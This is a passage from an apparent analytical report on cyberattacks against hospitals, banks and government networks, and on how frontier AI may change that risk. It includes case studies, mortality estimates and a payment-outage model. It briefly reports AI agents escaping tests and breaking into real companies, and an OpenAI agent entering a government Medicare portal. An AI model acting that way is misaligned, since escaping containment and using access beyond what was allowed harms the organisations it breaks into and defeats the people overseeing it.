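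The FBI's count nearly doubled from 238 in 2024. By contrast, Comparitech's more recent figures show that attacks worldwide rose by 14% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Attacks on hospitals, clinics and other direct providers rose by only 3%, and in the United States they fell by more than 7%. Most of the growth was among healthcare businesses such as drug makers, technology firms and billing companies, where attacks rose by 36%.

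Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hackers are using AI to speed up attacks on hospitals' virtual private networks, which staff use to log in from outside. That may well be true, but attacks on American providers fell, which is hard to reconcile with AI having already caused a wave of successful attacks by the middle of 2026. The gangs may have been limited by something other than breaking in, since they also have to negotiate with each victim and collect the money.

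British figures look far more alarming but deserve less weight. The security company SonicWall recorded 264,000 attack events at UK healthcare clients in the first five months of 2026, compared with 27,000 in all of 2025. It gives an average of about 11,000 events per sensor, which implies only about 24 sensors. SonicWall counted attempts rather than break-ins, and 41% of them targeted Log4Shell, a flaw that has had a fix since 2021. The company concludes that hospitals have not updated their software, but attempts alone can't show that. In its worldwide data, healthcare attack volumes fell by 17%, so the British surge may reflect a handful of newly exposed systems.

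### Mississippi, February 2026

The University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) runs seven hospitals and the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, which is equipped to treat the most severe injuries. Attackers compromised its network on 19 February. UMMC responded by shutting down all its network systems, including patient records (Dilworth, 2026, *UMMC clinic closures extend to Friday amid cyberattack recovery*). It also closed its clinics across the state and cancelled elective procedures.

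The hospitals stayed open. UMMC (2026) told staff the next day that surgeons had performed several emergency operations and that ambulances could come to the emergency department again, although the wired network and Wi-Fi were still down. Cancer staff restarted chemotherapy on 23 February, using paper charts. On 27 February, the medical centre's head, Woodward (2026), announced in *Cyberattack Update* that the records system would return the next day and clinics would reopen on Monday 2 March.

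For nine days, doctors and nurses worked on paper, some for the first time in their careers. UMMC's *This has pulled us together* (2026) describes nurses filing forms in an old mailbox and a pharmacist checking prescriptions by hand. The account is cheerful, and one nursing director says that patients were still getting great care. But another says that UMMC had suspended its normal auditing and surveillance so that staff could concentrate on patients. That was probably sensible, but it also made it hard for the hospital to notice if more things than usual were going wrong.

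Patients outside the hospital had less help. Dilworth spoke to a woman who had an appointment on the day of the attack to discuss a blockage in her carotid artery. Almost a week later she still couldn't reach UMMC to rebook, and feared a stroke. Our Tupelo's *Amid recovery from UMMC cyberattack, children with complex medical conditions* reports that patients across the state went without care, including children who depend on Mississippi's only dedicated children's hospital.

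The ransomware group Medusa claimed the attack in March and demanded $800,000. Comparitech, in *Cybercriminals say they hacked UMMC, demand ransom* (2026), could not verify the claim and did not know how the attackers got in. UMMC said only that neither a single user error nor a click on a malicious email caused the attack. Nobody has publicly reported that the attackers used AI, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because no forensic findings have been published.

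Federal investigators found that UMMC had identified risks to its systems as early as April 2005 but made no significant effort to manage them until after a breach reported in 2013. UMMC paid $2.75 million to settle, and the regulator closed the case in 2022 after UMMC documented its compliance. Its recovery in 2026 was fast by the sector's standards. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos, cited by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), only 22% of healthcare organisations fully recovered from ransomware within a week, and nearly 40% took more than a month.

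### New Mexico, October 2026

Staff at the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, detected an intrusion at around 11:30 am on Monday 26 October. About 40 minutes later, administrators asked healthcare workers to shut down and unplug their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The public notice, reproduced in KANW's *Ambulance Traffic Diverted, Clinical Appointments Cancelled and Classes Cancelled* (2026), told patients to stay away from every facility and said all ambulances were being sent to other hospitals.

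For several hours, New Mexico had no emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries. Associated Press' *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026) reports that two other health systems, Presbyterian and Lovelace, took additional patients. The university began bringing systems back at 2:30 that afternoon. By 10:27 p.m. all its hospitals had reopened, and clinics were due to see patients the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance*. The system handles about 900,000 outpatient visits a year, or about 3,500 per working day, so even a half-day closure would require rebooking more than a thousand appointments.

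An extortion group called BYOD claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines and the university's whole directory of Microsoft logins. Nobody has confirmed this claim, which would mean the group had administrative control. It is unclear whether the group tried to encrypt anything. The attackers played a voice message on hospital computers saying that they had stolen personal data. The voice was reportedly synthetic, which is the only sign of AI in public accounts of the attack. This is weak evidence, because ordinary software has been able to read text aloud for decades.

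In both states, the hospitals themselves switched off many of the systems that staff then had to do without. They had good reason to, because an intruder can't spread through a network that is down. But an attacker can therefore disrupt care without being able to stop any clinical system directly, as long as administrators can't quickly tell how far the intrusion has gone. An AI agent that got into a hospital's network by accident might have the same effect if someone noticed it and feared a serious attack.

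### Do patients die?

Some patients will always die during a cyber attack who would have died anyway. To estimate how many deaths an attack adds, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compared four groups of patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly serves people over 65. At the attacked hospitals they took the patients who were already in a bed when the attack began, and those whose stay had ended in the five weeks before. They took the same two groups at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state. The estimate is

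effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A is the share of patients who died in the attacked hospitals, C is the share in the comparison hospitals, and the subscripts mark patients still in hospital (1) and those whose stay had ended (0). Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, and the second bracket removes that difference. Looking only at people admitted beforehand matters too, because a hospital that turns ambulances away changes who arrives afterwards.

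Among patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, or by 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Either figure means 13 or 14 additional deaths for every 1,000 of these patients. The standard error on the first figure implies a wide 95% range, roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Hospitals also treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

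The same abstract gives the rise in deaths as 34 to 38%, the figure newspapers quote. That percentage is the increase divided by an average death rate of about 3.7%, but patients still in hospital when an attack starts are sicker than average. In the comparison hospitals, the death rate of equivalent patients was two to three percentage points higher than that of patients whose stay had ended, before any adjustment for illness. Their normal rate is therefore nearer 6%, and by this rough estimate the attack raised it by about a fifth to a quarter. The number of additional deaths is the same either way, but "a third more patients die" overstates the relative increase for the patients at risk.

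A more serious doubt is that McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days in their working paper. If attacks killed patients who would otherwise have lived, that measure should have risen too, unless the data were too noisy to show it. Hospitals without working systems may instead have discharged fewer dying patients to their homes or hospices, so more of them died on the wards. The main estimate was also smaller at that stage, at 0.77 points, and only marginally significant. However, the effect was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if disruption caused the deaths. Ransomware probably kills some hospital patients, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

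When an attacked hospital turns patients away, neighbouring hospitals take in most of them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose 15%, from 6,114 in the phase before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times also rose, and more patients left without seeing anyone. This is a before-and-after comparison in one place, so something else could have contributed to the crowding.

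Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, despite the crowding. This is reassuring about attacks on one hospital or one chain. It is little help in predicting the effects of an attack on every hospital in a city at once, because no working hospital nearby could take the patients.

### The death linked to Synnovis

Synnovis runs laboratory services for NHS hospitals in London. In June 2024, ransomware disrupted its blood testing and forced hospitals back to manual work. The attack affected cancer diagnosis and blood transfusions, according to ICT&health's *Cyberaanvallen op ziekenhuizen*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Outlines Coordinated Plan to Boost NHS Cyber Resilience* links the attack to a patient's death and reports 1,500 cancelled operations and appointments, though other accounts say thousands.

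King's College Hospital, where the patient died, said in 2025 that several factors had contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. This is about as clear as evidence from a single case gets, but it does not show that the patient would have lived with a prompt result. Investigators can find a late test in a patient's notes, but they will usually miss a slightly worse decision made because a doctor couldn't see an old scan. Confirmed individual deaths therefore probably understate the harm. Statistical studies can pick up such cases but can't identify the patients.

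### What the rules require

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule governs how healthcare organisations protect electronic patient data. In January 2025 the health department proposed a stricter version that would require annual penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), a set method of analysing risks, and a second proof of identity at login. In December 2025 more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and associations asked the government to withdraw the proposal and work with them on standards that would not add to their regulatory burden. The final version was due in May 2026, but according to TechTarget the government has postponed it to July 2027, so the old rule still applies.

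The objection about cost has some merit. A yearly test would give a small hospital a longer list of weaknesses, and Fortified's figures show that healthcare organisations fix few of the ones they already know about. Requiring a second proof of identity is better value, because it blocks many intrusions that use a stolen password, even if software flaws remain.

Hospitals must also report any breach of unsecured health information within 60 days of discovering it if it affects 500 or more people. UMMC had filed no such report by 23 April, 63 days after its attack. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Dilworth that hospitals may delay reporting in some situations, such as when they are still investigating how many records were stolen.

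The European Union's NIS2 directive sets mandatory security requirements for healthcare, energy, transport and digital infrastructure. Britain still relies on its own 2018 regulations, the NHS's security toolkit and an assessment framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which should broaden the existing duties, was still before Parliament in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Healthcare, Resilience And Critical National Infrastructure*. The NHS has begun to use a government code of practice on software security when choosing suppliers, and the Centre is helping one healthcare organisation identify which of its suppliers pose the greatest risk.

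## Banks and payment systems

Finance is probably the best defended of the three sectors. A large bank can pay people to watch its network day and night, which a 25-bed hospital can't, and its supervisors check their work. Banks also get more practice, since financial firms may face up to 300 times as many cyber attacks as other firms, according to an estimate cited in *Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The study also cites figures from 2020 in which finance had the shortest breaches of any sector, although firms still took more than half a year on average to notice one.

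British supervisors have testers imitate real attackers on firms' live systems under a scheme called CBEST, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Bank of England and two other regulators then pool the results from banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run markets and payment systems. Their 2025 report still found gaps in basic defences, especially slow patching and weak control over who can log in to what. If some of the world's most closely supervised firms have these faults, the first premise holds for finance too. The tests are weaker evidence about how long the faults last, because a bank has a strong reason to fix them once its supervisor has seen the results.

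Some weaknesses are hard to fix however much a bank spends. Many banks keep their accounts on core systems that are decades old, with newer apps built on top. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the board that monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, points out that the designers of such systems often did not have security in mind. Like hospitals, banks have to test updates and find a time to restart the software. Employees log in from home and outside brokers log in to submit applications, so there are many passwords to steal.

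Banks also share suppliers. In March 2020 Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, suffered an apparent ransomware attack. Eisenbach and colleagues write that it responded by disconnecting its servers, which left some customers unable to use its payment services.

### Data, money and payments

Stealing data takes the least access. If a broker portal displays other people's loan applications, an intruder who gets into it can copy them without further access. The ARTEX intruders in South Korea took personal data, and the FBI's notice, as reported, contains no indication that they moved money.

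To steal money, an intruder needs the rights of somebody who can order payments. Network administrators don't normally have authority to send a bank's money, but an intruder with administrative control may be able to reset or capture a payment clerk's credentials. If those credentials are easy to get another way, the intruder doesn't need administrative control. The payment must still pass any checks between the bank and the recipient.

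Interrupting payments is disruption, the fourth level of access. It can be easier than theft in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need to make anything look normal. Falsified records are worse than an outage, because a bank that can't trust its balances has to rebuild them before it can safely pay anyone. Payments on Fedwire, the main American system for large payments between banks, are final once made.

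Customers may not be able to use another bank while they wait. The Bank of England ran a cyber stress test in 2024, in which firms worked through their response to a severe incident. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that the test found wholesale payments, the large ones between financial firms, can be so complex and specially arranged that no other bank can take them over.

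### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In January 2016, intruders were inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Daily Star as *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect the computers it used for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. The intruders obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials, which let them order payments. They also installed six types of malware and logged in several times for practice.

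The intruders sent the orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. The New York Fed, which holds an account for Bangladesh Bank, received 35 orders worth nearly $1 billion in about four hours. It rejected all of them because they did not name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The intruders corrected the format and sent 35 more to the same recipients. This time five went through automatically, and $101 million left the account.

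The Fed blocked the other 30, worth $850 million according to Fortune (2016), partly by luck. The address of a Philippine bank due to receive much of the money contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led staff to look more closely at the orders.

Deutsche Bank saved another $20 million that was on its way to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation", and PYMNTS's *Hackers Steal $101M From Central Bank* reports that Deutsche Bank, which was handling the transfer, noticed the mistake and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. The remaining $81 million reached four accounts in the Philippines, and most of it was still missing when Reuters published its findings.

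| | Amount | Share of the sum requested |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | $951 million | 100% |
| Blocked in New York | $850 million | 89% |
| Paid, then recovered from Sri Lanka | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid into accounts in the Philippines | $81 million | 9% |

The thieves completely compromised the victim's own network but still failed to get 91% of the money. The checks could easily have stopped less of the theft, though, and a better check could have stopped all of it. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent fewer than two orders per working day and none to an individual, but now it was sending dozens in an afternoon, mostly to individuals. The New York Fed usually looked for unusual patterns a day later, whereas credit card companies do it in real time. When the Fed's staff queried 12 of the orders that evening, it was almost 4 am in Dhaka, and the intruders had sabotaged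 Bangladesh Bank's systems so that messages would not get through.

A language model probably wouldn't have misspelt "foundation", and it might have got the format right the first time. Thieves with AI could therefore avoid some of the mistakes that gave these thieves away. They would find it harder to disguise that a central bank was suddenly paying private individuals, because those payments were the purpose of the theft.

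Several checks can prevent a loss even after an intruder has administrative control. Limits cap what one person can send in a day or to a new recipient. A second employee may have to approve each large payment, ideally after phoning whoever requested it. Reconciliation compares the bank's own list of payments with the list kept by the bank that carried them out, to find orders that appear on only one. It usually finds a theft after the money has gone, which is why a weekend and a broken message system helped the thieves so much.

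These checks work only if the intruder can't change them. If the same administrator can raise the limit, approve the payment and edit the log, the bank has only one check. At Bangladesh Bank, the controls that worked were in New York and at Deutsche Bank, out of the intruders' reach.

### The theft from Binance

Cryptocurrency transfers usually have no intermediary bank that might question a strange order. Around 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by daily trading, nearly 80 times what Bangladesh Bank lost. On 31 October the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). President Trump said the same day that "we don't know if it's North Korea".

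By 12 November, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, about 43% of the stolen money, and the FBI had seized over $1.2 billion of that, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). Binance suspended withdrawals for a few days, but it could absorb the loss and promised to cover all of it from company funds. Bitcoin fell by almost 5%.

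Neither account reports that the thieves used AI. On the day it announced the seizure, the FBI also described North Korean thefts involving deepfake videos, but those were part of a separate scheme that took $400 million over 18 months. Until investigators publish more, the Binance case is evidence of how much skilled human intruders can steal from an exchange, but not of what AI can do.

### When a large bank can't send payments

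A theft mostly hurts whoever has to cover the loss, but an outage at one bank can spread because banks rely on money coming in from other banks during the day to make their own payments. Eisenbach and colleagues called their study a "pre-mortem" because it tried to work out how an attack would spread before one happened. They took the Fedwire payments for every day of 2018 and removed those sent by one of the five most active banks, which together account for almost half of all payments by value.

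The attacked bank can still receive money in this scenario, since Fedwire credits its account whether or not its computers work. It therefore soaks up cash all day and pays nothing out. Every other bank carries on paying exactly as it did on the real day. The economists then calculate how much each bank has left in its account at the Federal Reserve that evening, and count it as impaired if its balance is below

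threshold = average balance over the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

Suppose a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and its threshold is $8 billion. If the attacked bank fails to send it $3 billion due on an otherwise normal day, the first bank ends with $7 billion. It counts as impaired, although it still has that money and a claim on the attacked bank.

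On average, only 6% of the other institutions are impaired, but these hold 38% of bank assets because they include some of the largest institutions. The later journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gives a lower average of 31% of the network.

| What goes wrong | Result in the 2021 revision of the working paper |
|---|---|
| One of the five most active banks sends nothing for a day | Other banks holding 38% of assets are impaired |
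| Other banks also hold back payments to protect themselves | The impact grows by only about 1%, but many more payments go unsent |
| The outage lasts five days | The shortfall grows from $122 billion to an average of $1 trillion |
| A supplier to several large and medium-sized banks fails | Banks holding 60% of assets are impaired |

According to the abstract, the unsent payments amount to more than 2.5 times daily GDP. American GDP was about $20.6 trillion in 2018, so 2.5 days of it is between $140 billion and $210 billion, depending on whether one counts weekends. Banks move far more money each day than the economy produces, so this is 5 to 7% of the $2.8 trillion that Fedwire carried on an average day. The disruption would be serious, but most payments would still go through.

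The 38% figure is best read as the share of the banking system that might need help by evening. The calculation leaves out the obvious remedy, Federal Reserve lending to banks that are short of cash. It also assumes that the attacked bank can't send any payments all day, and even partial service would reduce the effect. Lending would help less if the missing money were never recovered. For the worst-affected banks (the 95th percentile), the shortfall equals 37% of their core capital, so permanently corrupted records could turn a shortage of cash into a real loss.

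In other ways the estimate may be too low. An attacker can choose when to strike, and attacking each bank on its worst day would increase the impact by about 63%. The effects would also vary by state. In the main scenario, 53% of Ohio's banking sector is impaired on average.

These figures estimate the damage an attack would do, not its probability. To cause the main scenario, an attacker would have to disrupt one of the country's largest banks for a whole day. Attacking through a supplier might be easier, and the estimated damage is greater, but the 60% probably includes the supplier's own customers, whereas the 38% excludes the attacked bank.

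The International Monetary Fund worries most about that kind of shared failure. Its *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argues that AI makes it more likely that attackers will find a flaw in widely used software and hit many institutions at once. Extreme losses could then leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency, and push them into selling assets at low prices. The article does not estimate the size or likelihood of these losses. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that in the wrong hands, models like Anthropic's Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

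In May the IMF identified two limits on attackers. The most capable models were not widely available, and the closed software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. Three months later, Calif built its PHP attacks with an OpenAI model, which suggests that the first has weakened. The second is also weaker than it looks, because closed software is often built on open components such as Java.

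### What supervisors have done about frontier AI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks that day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, similar to the one in the New York Fed's study.

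Other authorities soon followed. *A Mythos moment?*, a July paper by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, cites a report that the European Central Bank planned to question bankers about the model, and says the G7 countries promised in May to share more information and map the risks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, took its concerns to the G20 at the end of the summer, according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

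The authorities disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, and defenders to benefit more in the long run. The Bank of England agrees in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that frontier AI has increased the risks. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank considered it unclear which side would gain more.

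The ESRB argues mainly that AI shortens the time banks have to install fixes. Banks used to have weeks to test a published fix before widespread attacks began. An AI system can turn a published fix into an exploit in less than a day, possibly before a bank can safely install the fix. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use of these models is limited, but it is probably right about the shorter time, since attackers were already exploiting some new flaws within a day in 2025. Its conclusion about attackers' overall advantage is less certain, because payment limits and second approvals still work on an unpatched network, provided the intruder can't reach them.

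Aldasoro and colleagues make a similar argument about cost, noting that a defender has to protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. They estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These estimates are per attempt, so if an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. A cheaper model could therefore cost more per success. For example, with invented success rates, a $10,000 attempt that works three times in ten costs about $33,000 per success, while a $100 attempt that works once in a thousand costs $100,000.

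Either sum is tiny compared with $81 million. But an attacker who wants money has to get past each check after breaking in, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank lost most of the money at the next stage. One way in may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause an outage, so cheap attacks seem more worrying as a way to disrupt payments than as a way to steal money.

So far, supervisors have mostly issued guidance. In May the British authorities told firms to find and fix flaws faster, keep track of their suppliers and open-source software, consider automated defences, and prepare to recover quickly. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* says that none of these requirements is new. New rules may follow, since Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". LBC's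 *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that by September AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real companies, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee cited these incidents as a further reason for firms to prepare.

European banks also had trouble getting access to the models at all. According to the ESRB's July note, the first institutions allowed to use the restricted models for defence were mainly American. Some European institutions gained access later, but Anthropic then withdrew it, citing US export controls. A bank without access can't use the model to search its own software for weaknesses, but an attacker who steals the model or obtains a similar one could still use it to search that software.

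The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The register should help supervisors see when many banks depend on the same company. However, the ESRB warns that it might miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components they all use, and that some institutions don't have to keep one. A flaw in a component like Java could therefore affect many banks without the register showing that they all use it.

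No single bank has much reason to search such a component thoroughly, because it would pay the full cost while every other user shared the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as a reason for authorities to coordinate the search. The fixes would still have to be installed in live systems, and both the ESRB and the Bank of England expect more frequent updates to increase the risk of outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

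## Government networks and public services

A government consists of thousands of organisations that differ widely in their budgets and in what they need to protect. Defence and foreign ministries hold secrets that other states want, and they usually keep the most sensitive ones on separate networks. Tax and benefits offices hold data on nearly everyone, and households depend on their payments. Courts need case files that nobody has altered. A town council may provide housing and care for the elderly with only a few IT staff.

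Attackers target government networks of all kinds. About 40% of the 777 incidents that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled in the year to August 2021 were aimed at the public sector, including health services and the police, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The report covers central government in detail but excludes councils and anything classified as secret, so the public evidence is best for central government systems below that classification.

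### Old portals and small councils

Public bodies often keep websites running long after they stop paying much attention to them. The Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026 was an outdated system, according to Information Age, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. The portal held no secrets, so nobody had much reason to spend money protecting it. But a public portal has to accept visitors from anywhere, so its owner can't hide it from attackers.

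Councils run almost as many kinds of service as a national government, and each service tends to have its own software. In October 2020, criminals encrypted about 440,000 files at Hackney council in London, and some services did not return to normal until 2022. Britain's data protection regulator reprimanded the council in 2024 for failing to patch all its devices and for leaving a weak password on a dormant account that was still connected to its servers. The attackers used that account. Hackney serves more than a quarter of a million people, and smaller councils may well have fewer staff to look for forgotten accounts.

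### One login for many offices

Suppose the council in the fictional town of Northmere runs separate systems for housing, benefits and local tax. Staff don't want three passwords, so the council buys a central login service. When a clerk opens the benefits system, the login service checks her password and confirms her identity to the benefits system, which lets her in without checking again. An intruder who controls the login service can therefore enter all three systems, even if none of them has a flaw. If a contractor runs the same service for 12 councils, the intruder may be able to enter the systems of all 12.

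A central login also helps defenders, because the council can require a second proof of identity in one place and close a departing employee's access everywhere at once. It is probably safer than three neglected password lists. But a single break-in can expose every system that relies on it, and Calif's Java4Shell attacks worked on two such login products.

Intruders have already entered American government systems through shared platforms. FBI director Kash Patel said that hackers breached the bureau's jobs website through a vendor-managed platform (Evans, 2026, *Trump Picks Palantir’s Security Chief To Run CISA*). In late May and early June 2026, intruders reached the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal, state and local bodies use to exchange sensitive but unclassified information. Officials were using it to support the football World Cup at the time (SC Media, 2026, *DHS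 investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform*).

*DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the intruders targeted the network's servers and a SharePoint system for sharing documents, and that in July it was still unclear whether they had taken anything. Staff had twice dismissed warnings as false alarms, according to *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (Amir, 2026). The mistake is understandable in an office that sees false alarms every day, but detecting an intruder is only useful if somebody believes the alarm.

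### What British auditors found

Until April 2023, the British government mostly relied on departments to grade their own security. It then introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which outside reviewers check the grades. In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they considered critical, and reviewers checked 58 of them. The National Audit Office reports that several basic controls were weak across departments, including keeping track of equipment, watching for intruders and planning a response. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

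GovAssure left out the oldest systems because many of its recommended controls can't be applied to them. The auditors had only a brief survey about those systems, from March 2024.

| Legacy systems that departments reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | at least 228 | 100% |
| Rated red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would do great damage | 63 | 28% |
| No fully funded plan to fix or replace | 120 | 53% |

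The red rating covers operational failures as well as security, so the 63 red-rated systems are not necessarily all easy to hack. A system might be red because only two people still know how to repair it. The government also didn't know how well departments had isolated these systems from the rest of their networks, which strongly affects whether an intruder who breaks into an old portal can reach something valuable.

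Staff shortages and underfunding explain much of the weakness in government networks. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, which departments blamed on low pay and slow recruitment. Some departments had also cut back their security programmes since January 2023 to fund other priorities. Underinvestment made an October 2023 attack on the British Library more severe, and the library was still rebuilding its systems a year later.

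In March 2025, Members of Parliament questioned four senior government IT officials about the findings, Computer Weekly reports. In January 2026 the government published a Cyber Action Plan that includes more than £210 million and a new central unit to support departments. The money might help fill some of the vacancies fairly soon. But replacing an old system usually takes years, so the plan has probably made little difference yet to most of the 228.

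### What American auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for the old systems most in need of replacement. According to GAO's *Information Technology*, 24 agencies each named their worst three, which produced 69 systems, and the auditors scored these on age, supplier support, security risk and other attributes. Of the 11 with the highest scores, eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known vulnerabilities. Because these 11 were selected as the worst, the figures can't be used to estimate how many federal systems have such flaws.

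They do show that patching cannot fix some flaws. FedScoop quotes the auditors as saying that some of the vulnerabilities "cannot be remediated without modernization". Until an agency can replace such a system, it has to protect it by limiting who can connect to it. Of seven unfinished replacement projects that the auditors followed, agencies expected to complete four in the next few years and two in five years or more, while the seventh had no completion date.

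The auditors also keep a public list of recommendations that agencies haven't carried out. In January 2026, the State Department's chief information officer had 95, of which 71 were too sensitive to describe in public, according to GAO (2026). One of the public ones is to finish meeting the White House's requirements for event logs, which investigators need to work out what an intruder did. The Agriculture Department's equivalent list had 17, GAO (2026) reported. These totals don't show how much easier one department is to break into than the other, because a recommendation can concern anything from a missing log to an overdue budget review, and agencies that auditors visit more often get more of them.

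In November 2026, GAO's *Information Security* listed 40 open recommendations on "zero trust", a way of designing networks in which a machine gets no special access just for being inside. All 40 were new and agencies had not had time to act on them, so the gaps the audit describes are more useful than the total. The Agriculture Department's plan did not fully cover identifying who and what was on its network, and the Commerce Department's did not fully cover who was responsible for the work. Without these steps, an intruder who gets into one machine can probably reach the next one more easily.

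A June audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), found similar gaps in rented cloud systems. Some agencies did not continuously monitor all their security controls, and some had not written down how they would recover from an incident. Moving an old portal to a modern platform removes the unsupported software, but someone still has to monitor the new platform for security problems.

### Three days to patch

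Federal civilian agencies are among the few organisations that have to patch by law, because CISA can issue binding operational directives to them. CISA (2026) issued the current directive on 10 June 2026, replacing the 2021 directive behind the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and an older one on internet-facing systems. CISA linked the change partly to AI, which it said was increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

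The deadline now depends on four things, which ExecutiveGov lists:

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the public
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

If a flaw scores badly on all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on different systems. A tax office might have three days to fix it on the public filing portal, but longer on an internal server that nobody can reach from the internet.

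CISA hopes that agencies will find time for urgent fixes by postponing the others. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

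*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that the shortest deadline assumes a fix exists and that CISA has already listed the flaw. These assumptions leave a large gap. The Oracle web-server flaw, for example, went unlisted for seven months.

Little is known about how well agencies comply. They had until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, and under the 2021 directive they had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, SecurityWeek reports. Verizon, the telecoms company, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. Those figures aren't specific to federal agencies, which may do better because of the deadlines. But GAO found that by July 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also runs hospitals, had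 left two high-risk vulnerabilities open for 17 to 21 months, despite its own limit of 60 days.

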